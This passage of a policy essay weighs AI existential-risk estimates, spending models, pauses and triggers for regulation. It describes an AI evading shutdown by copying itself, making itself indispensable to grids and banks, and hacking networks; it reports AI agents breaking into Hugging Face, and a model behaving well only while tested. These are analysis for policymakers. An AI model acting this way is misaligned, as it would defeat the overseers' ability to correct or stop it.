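Fearon's chapter does give a more specific reason for a lower estimate. He argues that a country with AGI still couldn't safely invade a nuclear-armed rival, because the rival could destroy some of its cities. If he is right, it is less likely that one project could impose its will on the whole world, as Bostrom's argument requires. But Fearon's argument is about countries, which have cities to lose, and Rendall and colleagues worry most about an AI that has escaped the control of the country that built it.

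### What a tenfold discount does to spending

US government agencies value a statistical life at about $10 million when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. At that rate, removing a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per head (about $86,000). If someone cuts the risk estimate tenfold, to 0.1 percent, because the conditions for superintelligence are not yet met, removing the risk is worth $10,000 per person, which is still a large sum.

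These figures are upper limits because they assume the money removes the whole risk. A programme that removes a tenth of a 1 percent risk is worth at most $10,000 a person, or $1,000 after a tenfold discount. Each sum is also the total for the entire danger, spread over however many years the work takes.

The Stanford economist Charles Jones turns this reasoning into a model. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, imagines a society that divides its income each year between consumption and reducing the risk from AI. The danger comes once, at the end of a decade, and either kills everyone or passes. Spending lowers the risk according to this equation:

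> risk = (1 − φ)·δ₀ + φ·δ₀·e^(−αx)

Here δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the largest share of that risk that spending could remove, *x* is the amount spent, and α measures how well spending works. Because of the exponential, each extra dollar reduces risk by less than the one before. Spending is at its best level when another dollar spent on safety is worth as much as another dollar of consumption.

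In his main case, Jones sets δ₀ at 1 percent and assumes that money could remove half of the risk, and that spending a full year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. He values a life at the standard $10 million, about 180 times an average American's annual consumption, and gives no weight to future generations. The table shows how the recommended spending changes with the risk when the other inputs stay the same.

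| Extinction risk over the decade | Value per person of removing all of it | Best yearly spending, share of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $1,000,000 | about 40% |
| 2% | $200,000 | 23.2% |
| 1% | $100,000 | 15.8% |
| 0.5% | $50,000 | 8.3% |
| 0.1% | $10,000 | nothing |

The top row comes from solving Jones's equation for a higher risk than he uses in his main case. A tenfold discount from 10 percent to 1 percent cuts the recommended spending by about 60 percent, but the same discount from 1 percent to 0.1 percent eliminates it. The first dollar spent buys roughly $4 worth of safety at a 1 percent risk but about 40 cents' worth at 0.1 percent, so at the lower risk people do better to keep the dollar. The first dollar breaks even at a risk of about 0.24 percent.

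Readers need to convert their own estimates before using this table, because δ₀ is the risk of extinction over the coming decade without any protective spending. A 10 percent risk by 2100, spread evenly over the years, is about 1.4 percent for the coming decade. At that level, heavy spending now is optimal in Jones's model, but a tenfold discount lowers the risk to 0.14 percent, where the optimal spending is zero. An estimate that already assumes people will respond to the danger is too low to use as δ₀, and one that includes a loss of control without mass death is too high.

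The weakest inputs are about how well spending works, since nobody has measured how much any sum reduces the risk. If money could remove only a fifth of the risk instead of half, the best spending would fall from 15.8 to 5.9 percent of GDP. If the removable share were a fifth of what Jones assumes, the best spending would be zero. A sceptic about safety research can therefore reach the same recommendation as a sceptic about superintelligence without changing the probability. However, the finding that the best spending is zero at a 0.1 percent risk assumes that even the first dollars achieve little. A few cheap measures could work far better than that and be worth paying for at a much lower risk.

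Jones dealt with the uncertainty by running the model 10 million times with randomly chosen inputs, including a risk anywhere between 0 and 2 percent. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the runs and at least 1 percent in about two-thirds. In an interview with Gilson (2026), Jones said the right amount is "way bigger than anything we're spending now" and suggested at least 1 percent of US GDP, more than $310 billion a year.

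The average depends on the range Jones chose for the risk. Values between 0 and 2 percent were all equally likely, so only about one run in eight had a risk below the break-even point of the main case. Someone who thinks the true figure is probably 0.01 percent would get a much lower average. The model is most useful for finding which inputs a reader would have to believe to recommend spending nothing.

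### Why one in a billion is different from 1 percent

Multiplying a probability by the size of a harm can produce absurd results when the harm is vast. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) illustrates the problem with an AI that cares only about making paperclips. Someone claims to control the universe and threatens to eradicate paperclips on a cosmic scale unless the AI hands over a few resources. The AI thinks the chance that the threat is real is one in a trillion, but it could lose so many paperclips that it complies. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging, after Blaise Pascal's argument that even a small chance of heaven makes it rational to act as if God exists.

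Some arguments about existential risk have the same structure. *Exceeding Expectations* (2018), a paper on decision theory, cites Bostrom's estimate that a future civilisation might support the equivalent of 10⁵² human lives. Bostrom calculated that even if that figure has only a 1 percent chance of being right, lowering existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point is worth far more than a billion lives. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that this reasoning would always make existential risk everyone's top priority, however small the risk is.

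The objection is a good one when the estimated probability is one in a billion. If a life is valued at $10 million, removing a one-in-a-billion risk of death is worth one cent per person. To justify spending more, an advocate has to add the value of future lives, and estimates of how many there could be are little better than guesses. The probability estimate is just as unreliable, because even a one-in-a-million chance that a reasoning error matters is a thousand times larger. Somebody could also assign a probability of one in a billion to countless other dangers, including the danger that a protective measure itself causes a catastrophe. *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures* (2026) therefore proposes three requirements before such a calculation guides a decision: a lower bound on the probability, an upper bound on the harm, and a search for rival hypotheses that score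 as high.

If the probability is 1 percent, none of this is needed to justify action. Counting only people alive today is enough to reach the $100,000, few other dangers warrant comparable action, and an error of one in a million makes no difference. Shulman and Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports much more government spending on preventing catastrophes. They think a democratic government can't base its policy on the value of the far future, because that argument would also require extreme sacrifices from people alive now.

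People already take risks of about 1 percent seriously when lives are at stake. Price's example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 and killed its crew of seven. NASA's managers said they aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, while the engineers surveyed by the physicist Richard Feynman put it at about 1 in 100. Nobody would have called the engineers' worry a Pascal's mugging. Price argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less probable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Price also argues that the mugging objection doesn't apply to AI, because the claimed probabilities are "very far from tiny".

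The weak point in that reply is the word "claimed", given Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about where the claims come from. But missing conditions alone can't plausibly make a 10 percent risk negligible. If the chance of catastrophe given superintelligence is 20 percent, the chance that superintelligence arrives by 2100 would have to be 1 in 200 million to bring the risk down to one in a billion. No one has evidence about today's models that comes close to supporting a probability that low.

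Price places the burden of proof on those who dismiss the risk, because wrongly dismissing it would be so harmful. Narayanan and Kapoor place it on those who want restrictions. These positions are easier to reconcile than they look, because a small, uncertain probability can justify funding research or testing, which burdens other people little, without justifying a ban on something many people want to do.

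### Other uses for the money

Jones's model compares safety spending only with consumption, but a government could use the money to save lives in other ways. Suppose the United States spends $310 billion on AI safety in one year. At $10 million a life, that spending has to prevent 31,000 expected deaths to break even. Among roughly 340 million Americans, that means lowering the risk of extinction by about 0.009 percentage points, for example from 1 percent to 0.991 percent.

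If another programme could save a life for $1 million, the AI programme would have to do ten times as well and lower the risk from 1 percent to about 0.91 percent. After a tenfold discount, the entire risk is 0.1 percent, so the same spending would have to remove nine-tenths of it. A discount therefore matters most when the money has good alternative uses.

Critics also point out that present harms, such as biased algorithms and fraud, are certain. In an expected-value calculation, certainty is only a probability of 1. If a death is valued at $10 million, a certain loss of $1,000 counts as much as a 0.01 percent risk of death and a hundredth as much as a 1 percent risk. The objection is stronger when applied to remedies. An agency that audits hiring software can check a year later whether discrimination has fallen, but nobody can check whether a safety programme has lowered the chance of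 extinction from 1 percent to 0.9 percent. That is a reason to be cautious about how much safety spending achieves, but it would apply even if every condition for superintelligence had been met.

### Whether existential risk crowds out present harms

Another complaint is that just talking about extinction diverts attention and money from the harms AI is already causing. Swoboda and colleagues divide it into four claimed effects: more hype and investment, policy debates dominated by technology executives, companies steering discussion towards the future, and politicians legislating for the future instead of the present. For each effect, they ask whether it is real, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone from present harms.

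Swoboda and colleagues find little support for the complaint that attention to existential risk distracts from AI's present harms. Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold from 2022 to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation for the growth than fear of extinction. Executives have long dominated policy debates in other industries, usually by playing down risks, as tobacco companies did. California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems, and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models. Swoboda and colleagues concede that some trade-offs are possible. Removing biased material from training data, for instance, helps with a present harm but might do nothing about an existential one.

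The California example shows that a politician can attend to present harms during the debate about extinction, but not how many more laws on present harms there would have been without that debate. One of the paper's authors works for the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the effect on the public directly. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants, 1,500 in the United Kingdom and the rest in the United States. Some people read five news headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in a single style so that only the content would differ. Participants then rated how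 capable AI is of causing various outcomes and, in the later studies, how likely the outcomes were within ten years and how large their impact would be.

The headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms, and in the first study ratings of AI's capability to cause such harms rose by 0.18 points. In every group of the third study, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

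One result did suggest that reading about existential risk distracts people from immediate harms. In the second study, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but after a correction for the large number of hypotheses tested, the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.051). The third study, with 4,800 participants, found a change of 0.11 points in the opposite direction, too small to distinguish from chance, so the second study's result may well have been a fluke.

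These experiments are good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make people stop caring about bias or misinformation, at least immediately afterwards. They can't show the effects of years of such coverage, or how institutions respond. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also treats the results as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Regulators have limited budgets and staff time, so they could neglect present harms even if the public worried about both. Finding out would require records of how agencies and funders divided their money and staff before and after existential risk became a prominent subject.

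## Choosing between acting now and waiting for signs

Someone who takes the risk seriously might still want to delay most protective measures until the danger is closer, because regulators have limited staff and money. Waiting would do little harm if clear signs were sure to come in time, and some critics think they are.

### The checkpoints before a takeover

In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (2023), Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that somebody builds a superintelligence, and ask how it could wipe people out. Species have driven others extinct by competing with them for resources, hunting them, or changing their environment. Richards and colleagues argue that AI can't yet do any of these on its own.

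AI depends on people for its electricity, chips and networks. It could do without people only if machines did all the mining, shipping, chip-making, power generation and cable-laying. Until then, killing everyone would cut off its own supplies, which a superintelligence would presumably realise. Robots are improving much more slowly than software, so full automation is a long way off, and each major step towards it gives people a chance to intervene. AI can't hunt people either. It could kill a great many if it controlled weapons of mass destruction, but governments would first have to build autonomous versions of those weapons. AI's effect on the climate depends on how many data centres people choose to build.

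Richards and colleagues call these steps "natural checkpoints" and conclude that people will know in advance when the danger is becoming credible. They would continue some research on extinction but not make it a global priority. They compare the risk to that of an asteroid strike, a known danger on which governments spend relatively little.

The argument is good against sudden extinction, because an AI that killed the people who run power stations might soon have no power. It doesn't cover a permanent loss of control, since an AI could leave everyone at work and make the important decisions itself. It also doesn't cover a small group that uses AI to make a pathogen. Richards and colleagues accept that flawed or misused AI could contribute to millions of deaths without being superintelligent.

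Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the argument with five checkpoints, at which people can decline to build a superintelligence, keep control of the resources it needs, avoid automating the whole economy, keep it away from weapons, or switch it off. The psychologist Steven Pinker's advice about a doomsday computer was "don't build one". Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, once asked whether people wouldn't notice the threat and turn the computers off, though he has since said that misuse of AI could be an existential risk.

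Swoboda and colleagues think all the checkpoints after the first rest on an underestimate of what a superintelligence could do. It could make money on financial markets, persuade or impersonate people, and break into military networks through software flaws nobody else has found. It would expect people to try to switch it off, so it could store copies of itself in many places or make itself so essential to power grids and banks that a shutdown would cause chaos.

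This reply sometimes moves too quickly from what a superintelligence could work out to what it could get done. Turning money stolen online into a chip factory would take years. But an AI could pay people to build one, and companies are already automating for their own reasons, so there may never be a moment when anyone decides whether to automate the economy. AI has also taken access nobody gave it. For example, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Real AI Race Isn’t About Models. It’s About Compute* recounts how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. People discovered the break-in, so it was also a warning sign of the kind Richards and colleagues expect.

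Declining to build a superintelligence is the most promising checkpoint, but people would have to recognise that they were about to build one and then cooperate to stop. Swoboda and colleagues doubt that they would do either. Abilities can appear unexpectedly, and the tools for looking inside a model sometimes give explanations that are plausible but wrong. Competing companies also have reason to play down evidence that would stop them. International cooperation would be difficult but may be possible. *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* (Zhuang, 2026) reports that Chinese officials have pushed back against calls for a slowdown, while the country's technology and policy experts are sceptical but have not rejected the idea.

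### Whether the answers will come in time

Arvind Narayanan doubts that governments should use risk estimates, but in Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* he says he assumes a clear warning would come before it was too late. If none came, he thinks the most likely reason would be that people hadn't done enough. Because the warning depends on people's efforts, even those who want to wait need to fund ways of noticing it.

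Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, wants to pause AI development now because he expects several basic disagreements about AI's future and safety to remain unsettled until it is too late to change course. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), he puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50 percent and thinks that what people do in the next two to ten years will decide the outcome. He says the figure, which reflects those disagreements, isn't precise.

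In an interview with Reed recorded in June 2026, Irving said he expects a "phase shift" as models move beyond human intelligence. If he is right, a method that controls today's models might fail on more intelligent ones, and the decisive test would come only when failure was already dangerous.

Research on agents that lie and cheat shows that some important questions do get answered earlier. Irving's essay makes a convincing case against waiting for every dispute to end. But people who can't wait for certainty still have to choose between a pause and cheaper measures, and that choice depends on how long each takes and what it costs.

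### A rule for when to begin

The lead time of a protective measure is how long it takes to work once somebody decides to adopt it, and for new laws it can be long. Amodei (2026) warns in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI could go from a toy to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" in the several years Congress can take to act. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, so he has an interest in how people see AI's progress, but few people would dispute that Congress can be this slow.

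A simple rule compares the danger during the lead time with the cost of an early start:

> begin now if (chance that somebody meets the condition within the lead time) × (loss avoided by being ready sooner) > (extra cost of beginning early)

Suppose a government wants an agency that can test the most capable models, and needs two years to pass the law and two more to hire and train the staff. If the last missing condition for superintelligence is more than five years away, the government can start next year and still be ready. If it is less than four years away, the agency will be late even if the government starts today, but waiting until the condition is met would delay it further.

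A forecaster might put the median date for the condition at 2060 but still give a 10 percent chance that it is met in the next four years. The rule doesn't use the median date. With a 10 percent chance, starting now is worthwhile if being ready sooner would avoid a loss more than ten times the extra cost. If starting early costs an extra $5 billion, the avoided loss has to exceed $50 billion. At $10 million a life, that is equivalent to preventing 5,000 expected deaths, or cutting the risk of extinction for 340 million Americans by about 0.0015 percentage points.

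The table shows by how many percentage points a measure would have to cut extinction risk if the condition were met within four years.

| Extra cost of beginning early | Forecaster gives 10% to the next four years | Forecaster gives 1% |
|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | 0.0015 | 0.015 |
| $1 trillion | 0.3 | 3 |
| $10 trillion | 3 | 29 |

A tenfold discount therefore hardly affects the case for the $5 billion measure, which needs to reduce the risk only slightly with or without the discount. But it rules out the $10 trillion measure for anyone who puts the chance of catastrophe given superintelligence at 20 percent, because the measure would have to lower that chance by 29 percentage points, which is impossible.

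Forecasters who give a distant median date often also give a substantial chance of arrival in the near term. The LEAP experts' median year for AGI is 2050, but they put the chance of it by 2039 at roughly 20 percent. Spread evenly over the years, that comes to about 6 percent for the next four. Someone who says only that AI is "decades away" leaves out this near-term chance, which matters most in deciding whether to act now or wait for signs.

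In the rule, checkpoints matter for how much warning they give. If a reliable sign always appears five years before the danger, and nobody has seen it yet, a measure that takes four years to prepare can wait. If the sign appears only one year before, the danger could still arrive in the second, third or fourth year, before the measure is ready. Any time between meeting the last missing condition and the arrival of superintelligence also counts as warning. Richards and colleagues may well be right that a fully automated economy would give decades of warning, but a theft of model weights or a break-in at a laboratory might give none.

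### What a false alarm costs

Acting early has downsides beyond the extra expense. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), Amodei mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, but he still wants to slow the growth in its capabilities so that work on the risks can keep up.

About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths, each year of delay would lead to roughly 6 million more deaths, the same expected number as a 0.075 percent risk of extinction for 8 billion people. Suppose a one-year pause would cut the extinction risk by one percentage point, but only if superintelligence would otherwise have arrived before people were ready. The pause would then prevent more expected deaths than it caused if the chance of such an early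 arrival were above about 7.5 percent. If the pause would cut the risk by only a fifth of a point, the chance would have to be above about 37.5 percent.

These thresholds depend on a guess about medicine and on the assumption that everyone pauses. If some countries or companies carried on, the pause would delay fewer cures but would also remove less of the danger. It might even increase the danger if the least careful developers were the ones who continued.

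Restrictions can also concentrate power. Richards and colleagues point out that limits on the open release of models, meant to prevent an AI from escaping control, could hinder efforts to make AI more transparent and prevent monopolies. Amodei acknowledges that people accuse Anthropic of regulatory capture, or wanting rules that protect it from competitors. A licensing system that only three companies can afford would give those three a great deal of influence even if superintelligence never came.

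Rules also tend to outlast the reasons for them, because agencies and the companies that the rules protect defend them. A law can include an expiry date so that supporters have to make the case for it again. But a company may wait for the law to lapse, so an expiry date suits a temporary precaution better than a permanent prohibition.

### Which measures to begin now

Protective measures differ so much in cost that a single decision to act or wait makes little sense. The table applies the timing rule to five kinds of measure. The threshold range for a ban extends the pause calculation to ten years and assumes that the ban would cut the risk by two to five percentage points. The other thresholds are rough judgements.

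| Measure | When to begin | Chance of superintelligence within the lead time that makes it worthwhile | Cost if the alarm is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| General resilience | Now | Almost none | Spending on backups that also help in ordinary failures |
| Disclosure and incident reporting | Now | Well under 1% | Staff time and some commercial secrets |
| Outside testing | Now, for the most capable models | About 1% | Later releases and possibly false reassurance |
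| Tools for slowing development | Build now, use on a trigger | A few percent | Closer surveillance of computing, which governments could abuse |
| A ban of ten years | Draft now, adopt on a trigger or a high estimate | About 15 to 40% | Lost benefits, protected companies, rules that are hard to repeal |

Resilience is a society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, whatever its cause. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call it the most neglected defence against AI's risks and want it to become central. They take AI's potential seriously but think the speed of human and organisational change will limit how fast it transforms society. Resilience is already needed. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, warn that AI is becoming integral to America's critical infrastructure faster than operators can guard against the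 risks.

Hospitals and power grids that can run without AI would help in an ordinary outage. They would also make it more practical to shut AI down, which partly addresses Swoboda and colleagues' worry that people won't dare switch off a system on which everything depends. Resilience would probably do more against misuse and less capable AI than against an AI that can outthink every defender, so it mainly reduces the part of a risk estimate that doesn't depend on superintelligence.

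Disclosure is valuable because AI companies see the signs first. Amodei says that safety advocates, including Anthropic, long focused on transparency laws and similar steps because these prepared governments to react quickly later. Many policymakers were unwilling to do more while AI looked like an ordinary consumer product. In The Cognitive Revolution's *AGI Lab Transparency Requirements & Whistleblower Protections*, policy analyst Dean Ball and former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo discuss proposals that would also protect employees who report dangers. This protection matters most when a company has a reason to omit something from its official reports.

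Outside testing burdens a company more, because it may have to hold back a finished model while testers examine it. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes that the law require risk assessments and outside testing, and that evaluators work inside the companies. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes these evaluators as having access like an employee's, which would make it harder for a company to control what they see. Amodei also wants governments to be able to block risky training.

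The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* asked for tools that would make a slowdown possible. Amodei's proposal includes one, a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model may help to build its successor. This would limit a company to about four to six generations a year, however fast its AI researchers worked. The rule would have little effect while each generation takes many months, and a large effect if AI research suddenly sped up. Someone who doubts that an intelligence explosion will happen should therefore expect this precaution to cause little delay. A company could get around the rule, though, by making ten improvements of 7 percent each. None would make the model "much stronger", but together they would nearly double its ability.

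None of these tools can work until security is in place. In a podcast interview (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*), Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, said that AI companies should pause further algorithmic progress until they can protect their models' weights and their research secrets. Otherwise, he argues, China could steal a superintelligence in the middle of an intelligence explosion, and the company that built it could no longer slow down even if it saw its models going wrong. Better security takes time to install and also protects against ordinary thieves, so companies have good reason not to delay it.

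### Banning something that does not exist

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which has not become law. The bill would outlaw superintelligence and systems with listed "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and set up a Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). Many supporters of a ban also want a treaty, because a national ban would leave developers in other countries free to continue.

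Governments have banned weapons pre-emptively, despite sceptics' objection that nobody can ban what doesn't exist. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 prohibits putting nuclear weapons in orbit, where no country had stationed any, and in 1995 governments agreed to prohibit lasers designed to blind soldiers before any army had used them widely. An early ban can be easier to agree on because no company or army yet depends on what it forbids.

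The sceptics' better point is that a ban on superintelligence is hard to define. Inspectors can recognise a nuclear weapon, but they couldn't tell that a half-trained model was about to become superintelligent. A workable ban would therefore have to cover things that already exist, such as very large training runs or AI research without human supervision. It would include some harmless systems and miss some dangerous ones, and its harms would start at once, as the headline in Reason suggests. Such a ban would be easier to enforce, but if the alarm were false, it would do much more harm than a ban on superintelligence itself, which would do little.

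### What Kokotajlo and Erdil agree on

A November 2026 debate shows that a large difference in probability may matter little for the cheaper measures. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Kokotajlo, now at the AI Futures Project, and Google DeepMind researcher Ege Erdil discuss whether an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50 percent and Erdil at about 20 percent.

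Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about whether AI could keep improving rapidly on a fixed stock of chips. Erdil thinks the evidence supports at most a 10 to 20 percent chance of that in the next three years. Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI research will become fully automated in 2027, and expects today's limitations, such as the need for huge amounts of data, to disappear fairly quickly afterwards. Unless companies slow down substantially, he expects people to lose control to misaligned AI within a couple of years, though he doesn't expect everyone to be dead by then.

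According to Patel, both think that either probability is high enough for society to need a sensible plan. They also agree that the United States should stop antagonising China if superintelligence will require a global treaty. Erdil, whose median date for full automation is 2040, is an example of a forecaster with a later median who still sees a substantial chance of it happening in the next few years.

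They do disagree about a pause, which Erdil considers premature. One argument for waiting is in the episode's subtitle, "If we pause now, people still won't understand what's at stake." A pause that most people thought pointless might soon collapse and make the next one harder to get. By the rough thresholds above, a 50 percent chance is enough to justify a ten-year ban, but a 20 percent chance is enough only if the ban would work very well. Both probabilities are far above the thresholds for resilience, disclosure, testing and preparing to slow down.

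Discounting a risk estimate changes a decision only if the threshold for adopting some measure lies between the old estimate and the new one. Lowering the estimate from 50 to 20 percent may remove the case for a ban, but lowering it from 20 to 5 percent should hardly affect plans for testing.

### Triggers that would start a stronger measure

A government that delays its costliest measures needs to decide in advance what would end the delay. A trigger is an observable event, agreed beforehand, that starts a stronger measure or a new estimate. "Signs of dangerous AI" is too vague to be one, because people who disagree now would disagree about the signs as well. These are more specific:

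| Trigger | What it would start | How people could miss it or game it |
|---|---|---|
| Outside testers find that an AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | A halt to release and a new risk estimate | A model that recognises the test behaves well until it ends |
| AI runs the research on a leading model for three months with no person choosing the direction | The waiting period between generations | The company has an employee approve every step without reading it |
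| A deployed system keeps getting better at an unfamiliar job for months without retraining | A new estimate of when superintelligence could arrive | The company uses the system only internally |
| An AI breaks into outside systems and keeps its access for a week | A security review before training resumes | The victim never notices |
| A chip factory runs for a month without staff | A review of how much AI still depends on people | Automation spreads across thousands of sites and none is fully automatic |

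A single measurement near the threshold, such as Anthropic's 1.97 against a factor of 2, can lead people to argue about the result instead of acting on it. A trigger should therefore specify who does the measuring and how they will treat uncertain results. It also needs updating because software improves. At the pace Chan and colleagues cite, a developer in two years could match today's best model with about a fortieth of the computing power, and a trigger based only on the size of a training run would miss that model.

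Several triggers together are harder to miss, but they also produce more false alarms. Suppose there are three, each with a 60 percent chance of giving warning in time and a 5 percent chance of a false alarm each year:

| Rule for responding | Chance of warning in time | Chance of a false alarm each year |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of the three | 94% | 14% |
| At least two of the three | 65% | 0.7% |

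Any one trigger can justify a small response, such as a new round of testing. A pause should require two, unless the danger is so great that a false alarm every seven years or so is acceptable. The calculation assumes that the triggers fail independently, but a company that hides its best model could make all three fail at once. At least one trigger should therefore rely on information the company doesn't control.

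Even a well-chosen trigger works only if someone acts on it. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, argues that promises to pause under certain conditions aren't necessarily easier to get than a pause. A company that makes such a promise must later act on ambiguous evidence, including guesses about what its rivals will do, and companies rarely do that. Irving would prefer a company to stop first, on its own terms, move its staff to alignment and products, and resume training if nobody follows. That limits what the company loses by going first, though rivals who expect it to resume have less reason to join.

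Companies' record on voluntary pauses supports some of this pessimism. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published a letter calling for a six-month pause on the largest AI experiments, but no leading lab joined, according to Swoboda and colleagues. Anthropic had made its own commitments to pause but dropped the unilateral ones in February 2026, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026).

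Nine months later, Anthropic did slow down a little. Amodei announced in November that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment, while smaller-scale research continued. He said no incident had prompted the delay. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new leading model for capabilities research. In December, the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. A government that needs four years to prepare can't rely on such short voluntary delays, so it has to begin earlier or secure the legal power to impose longer ones.
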